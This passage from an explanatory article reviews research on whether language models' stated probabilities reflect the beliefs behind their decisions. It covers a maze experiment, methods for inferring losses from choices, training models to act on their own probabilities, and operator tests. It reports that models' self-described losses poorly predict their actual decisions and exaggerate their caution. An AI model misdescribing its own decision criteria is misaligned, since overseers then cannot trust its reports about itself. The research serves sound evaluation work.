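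The size of the improvement is uncertain because part of the smaller gap may reflect a better fit. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two stages. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%.

Other observations don't depend on the fitted values. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still moved that way. In a separate set of 1,276 decisions, the preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers also tracked the model's answers to six questions about the grid, and only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. In this model, at least, most changes in the preferred move had some cause other than a corrected fact.

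### Inferring losses from choices

When a model makes a poor choice, its user has to find out whether the belief or the losses were at fault. The choice alone can't settle this. Suppose a type of machine is faulty only 2% of the time and the usual inspection losses apply. Running has an expected loss of 2 and stopping has a loss of 10, so the model should run it. Instead the model stops it, which either of these explanations would fit:

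| | Odd belief | Odd preference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fault | 20% | 2% |
| Loss from running a faulty machine | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss of running | 20 | 20 |
| Loss of stopping | 10 | 10 |
| Action | Stop | Stop |

In the first case the operator should correct the probability, and in the second, how the model weighs losses. Watching more choices may not show which case applies. If one model's fault probabilities were ten times too high for every machine, and another model weighed faults ten times too heavily, their expected losses would always match. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, reaches a similar conclusion for a general statistical model of choice. Beliefs and preferences affect choices only through expected utility, so a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other, and realistic amounts of data barely separate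 them. In his simulations, adding choices with known probabilities made preferences identifiable in principle but narrowed their estimated range by less than 1%.

A measurement of the belief resolves the ambiguity. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, again asked for probabilities and decisions separately, using the same four models and medical tasks. They then looked for the losses that made the observed decisions most likely under

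$$\Pr(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{-L(a,p)}}{\sum_b e^{-L(b,p)}}$$

where $p$ is the stated probability for evidence $x$. The expected loss $L$ depends on the losses from a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, and the researchers interpret only the ratios between these.

With two actions, the calculation is simple. If a model is equally likely to stop or run a machine when it states a 10% probability of a fault, then 0.9 times the loss from a needless stop equals 0.1 times the loss from a missed fault, so a missed fault counts nine times as much. If the model believed 10% but stated 2%, the same calculation would give a ratio of 0.98/0.02 = 49. Errors in the stated probability become errors in the inferred losses, so this method relies on the kind of belief that the independence test examines. In the medical study, adding random noise to the probabilities changed the median ratios by at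 most 2.5%, but random noise is less of a threat than consistent understatement.

The researchers also asked the models which losses they would use. These self-reported losses, combined with the stated probabilities, predicted only 24–60% of the models' decisions. The inferred losses matched 61–82%, but they had some advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the decisions. Even so, a self-report that predicts a quarter of a model's decisions is a poor guide to its behaviour. All the models tended to exaggerate how heavily they weighed a missed illness compared with a false alarm.

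When the prompt specified which losses to use, the inferred ratios usually moved towards the specified ones, but they often fell short or overshot, and in some cases moved the wrong way. Giving the models a probability made their decisions more consistent, matching the inferred losses 85–100% of the time. But it also changed those losses, and the models acted as if deferring now carried a larger loss. An operator who adds a calibrated fault probability to the prompt therefore can't assume that the model will still weigh losses as it did before.

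### Training models to act on their own probabilities

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* found that, even in simple cases, small models' direct decisions often contradicted the probabilities they stated. Their probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned what was at stake, although the evidence hadn't changed. The study trained six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, labeled by their developers as having 2 to 12 billion parameters, to avoid both errors.

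The researchers first asked each model for a probability five times, showing it only the evidence, and took the average. They then presented the same evidence with two losses, $c_{\text{FP}}$ for acting needlessly and $c_{\text{FN}}$ for failing to act when the event occurs. Acting is the better choice when the probability is at least

$$p^* = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}}}$$

which for the inspection example is 10/(10 + 90) = 0.1. The training target was the model's own average probability, together with the action that follows from it. The true outcome played no part. One version of the training used short answers, and the other wrote out the calculation.

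The cases came from 20 datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. Each decision appeared in eight framings, including insurance, betting and a choice of whether to intervene. To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers kept five datasets out of training. They also left out two framings at a time, sometimes along with everything that resembled them.

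Training on short answers reduced contradictory decisions for every model in every test. The improvement carried over almost fully to new fields, but less well to new framings. On framings unlike any in training, 16–43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Writing out the calculation worked best on familiar framings, where three of the larger models made errors in fewer than 2% of cases. But on entirely new kinds of framing, three trained models did worse than their untrained versions did with step-by-step reasoning.

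Short-answer training also made stated probabilities more stable. When the untrained models answered directly, mentioning the losses shifted their stated probabilities by 16–24 percentage points beyond sampling noise. Training cut this shift to 2–12 points. The shift changed little with new framings but doubled or tripled in new fields.

The researchers also tested whether models could detect when a prompt lacked the information needed to calculate a decision. In half the prompts, they replaced one or both losses with irrelevant details of the same length. Untrained models answering directly correctly identified which losses were missing, if any, in 11–43% of cases. Short-answer training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models. The best overall arrangement used two trained models, one to check that both losses were present and one to make the decision. It handled 88–99% of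 cases correctly for five of the six base models.

This training makes a model's decisions consistent with its probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong. For example, a collapsed model that gives every machine a zero chance of a fault would learn to output zero and run every machine.

### How much a stated probability reveals

Smolin and Wilder's results support the view that capable models hold usable degrees of belief, since one number per case predicts most of what they do. The failed independence tests support the more cautious view that a stated probability is only a rough indicator of the belief behind an action. These views are compatible because a stated probability can account for most of a model's choices and still omit information about the machines that its actions reveal.

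The cautious view is the better guide for small or older models, whose decision thresholds shift with the wording. The evidence for relying on stated probabilities is stronger for the best models, but it comes from short, self-contained questions with two possible states. In the maze, which involved a series of moves, a model sometimes acted against facts it had reported correctly, though this result comes from one small model in one grid.

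An operator can run the independence test on past machines by asking for a probability and an action in separate conversations, then comparing the fault rates of stopped and running machines within each band of stated probabilities. The test needs a fair number of records, because with 50 machines in each group, a difference between fault rates of 25% and 15% could easily be due to chance. The operator should also change the stated losses, for instance by raising the loss for stopping from 10 to 30, and check that the model's implied threshold moves from about 10% to about 30%. If it doesn't, the model shouldn't make the decision. If the actions carry extra information about faults, the operator can still use them as a second input when recalibrating the model's probabilities.
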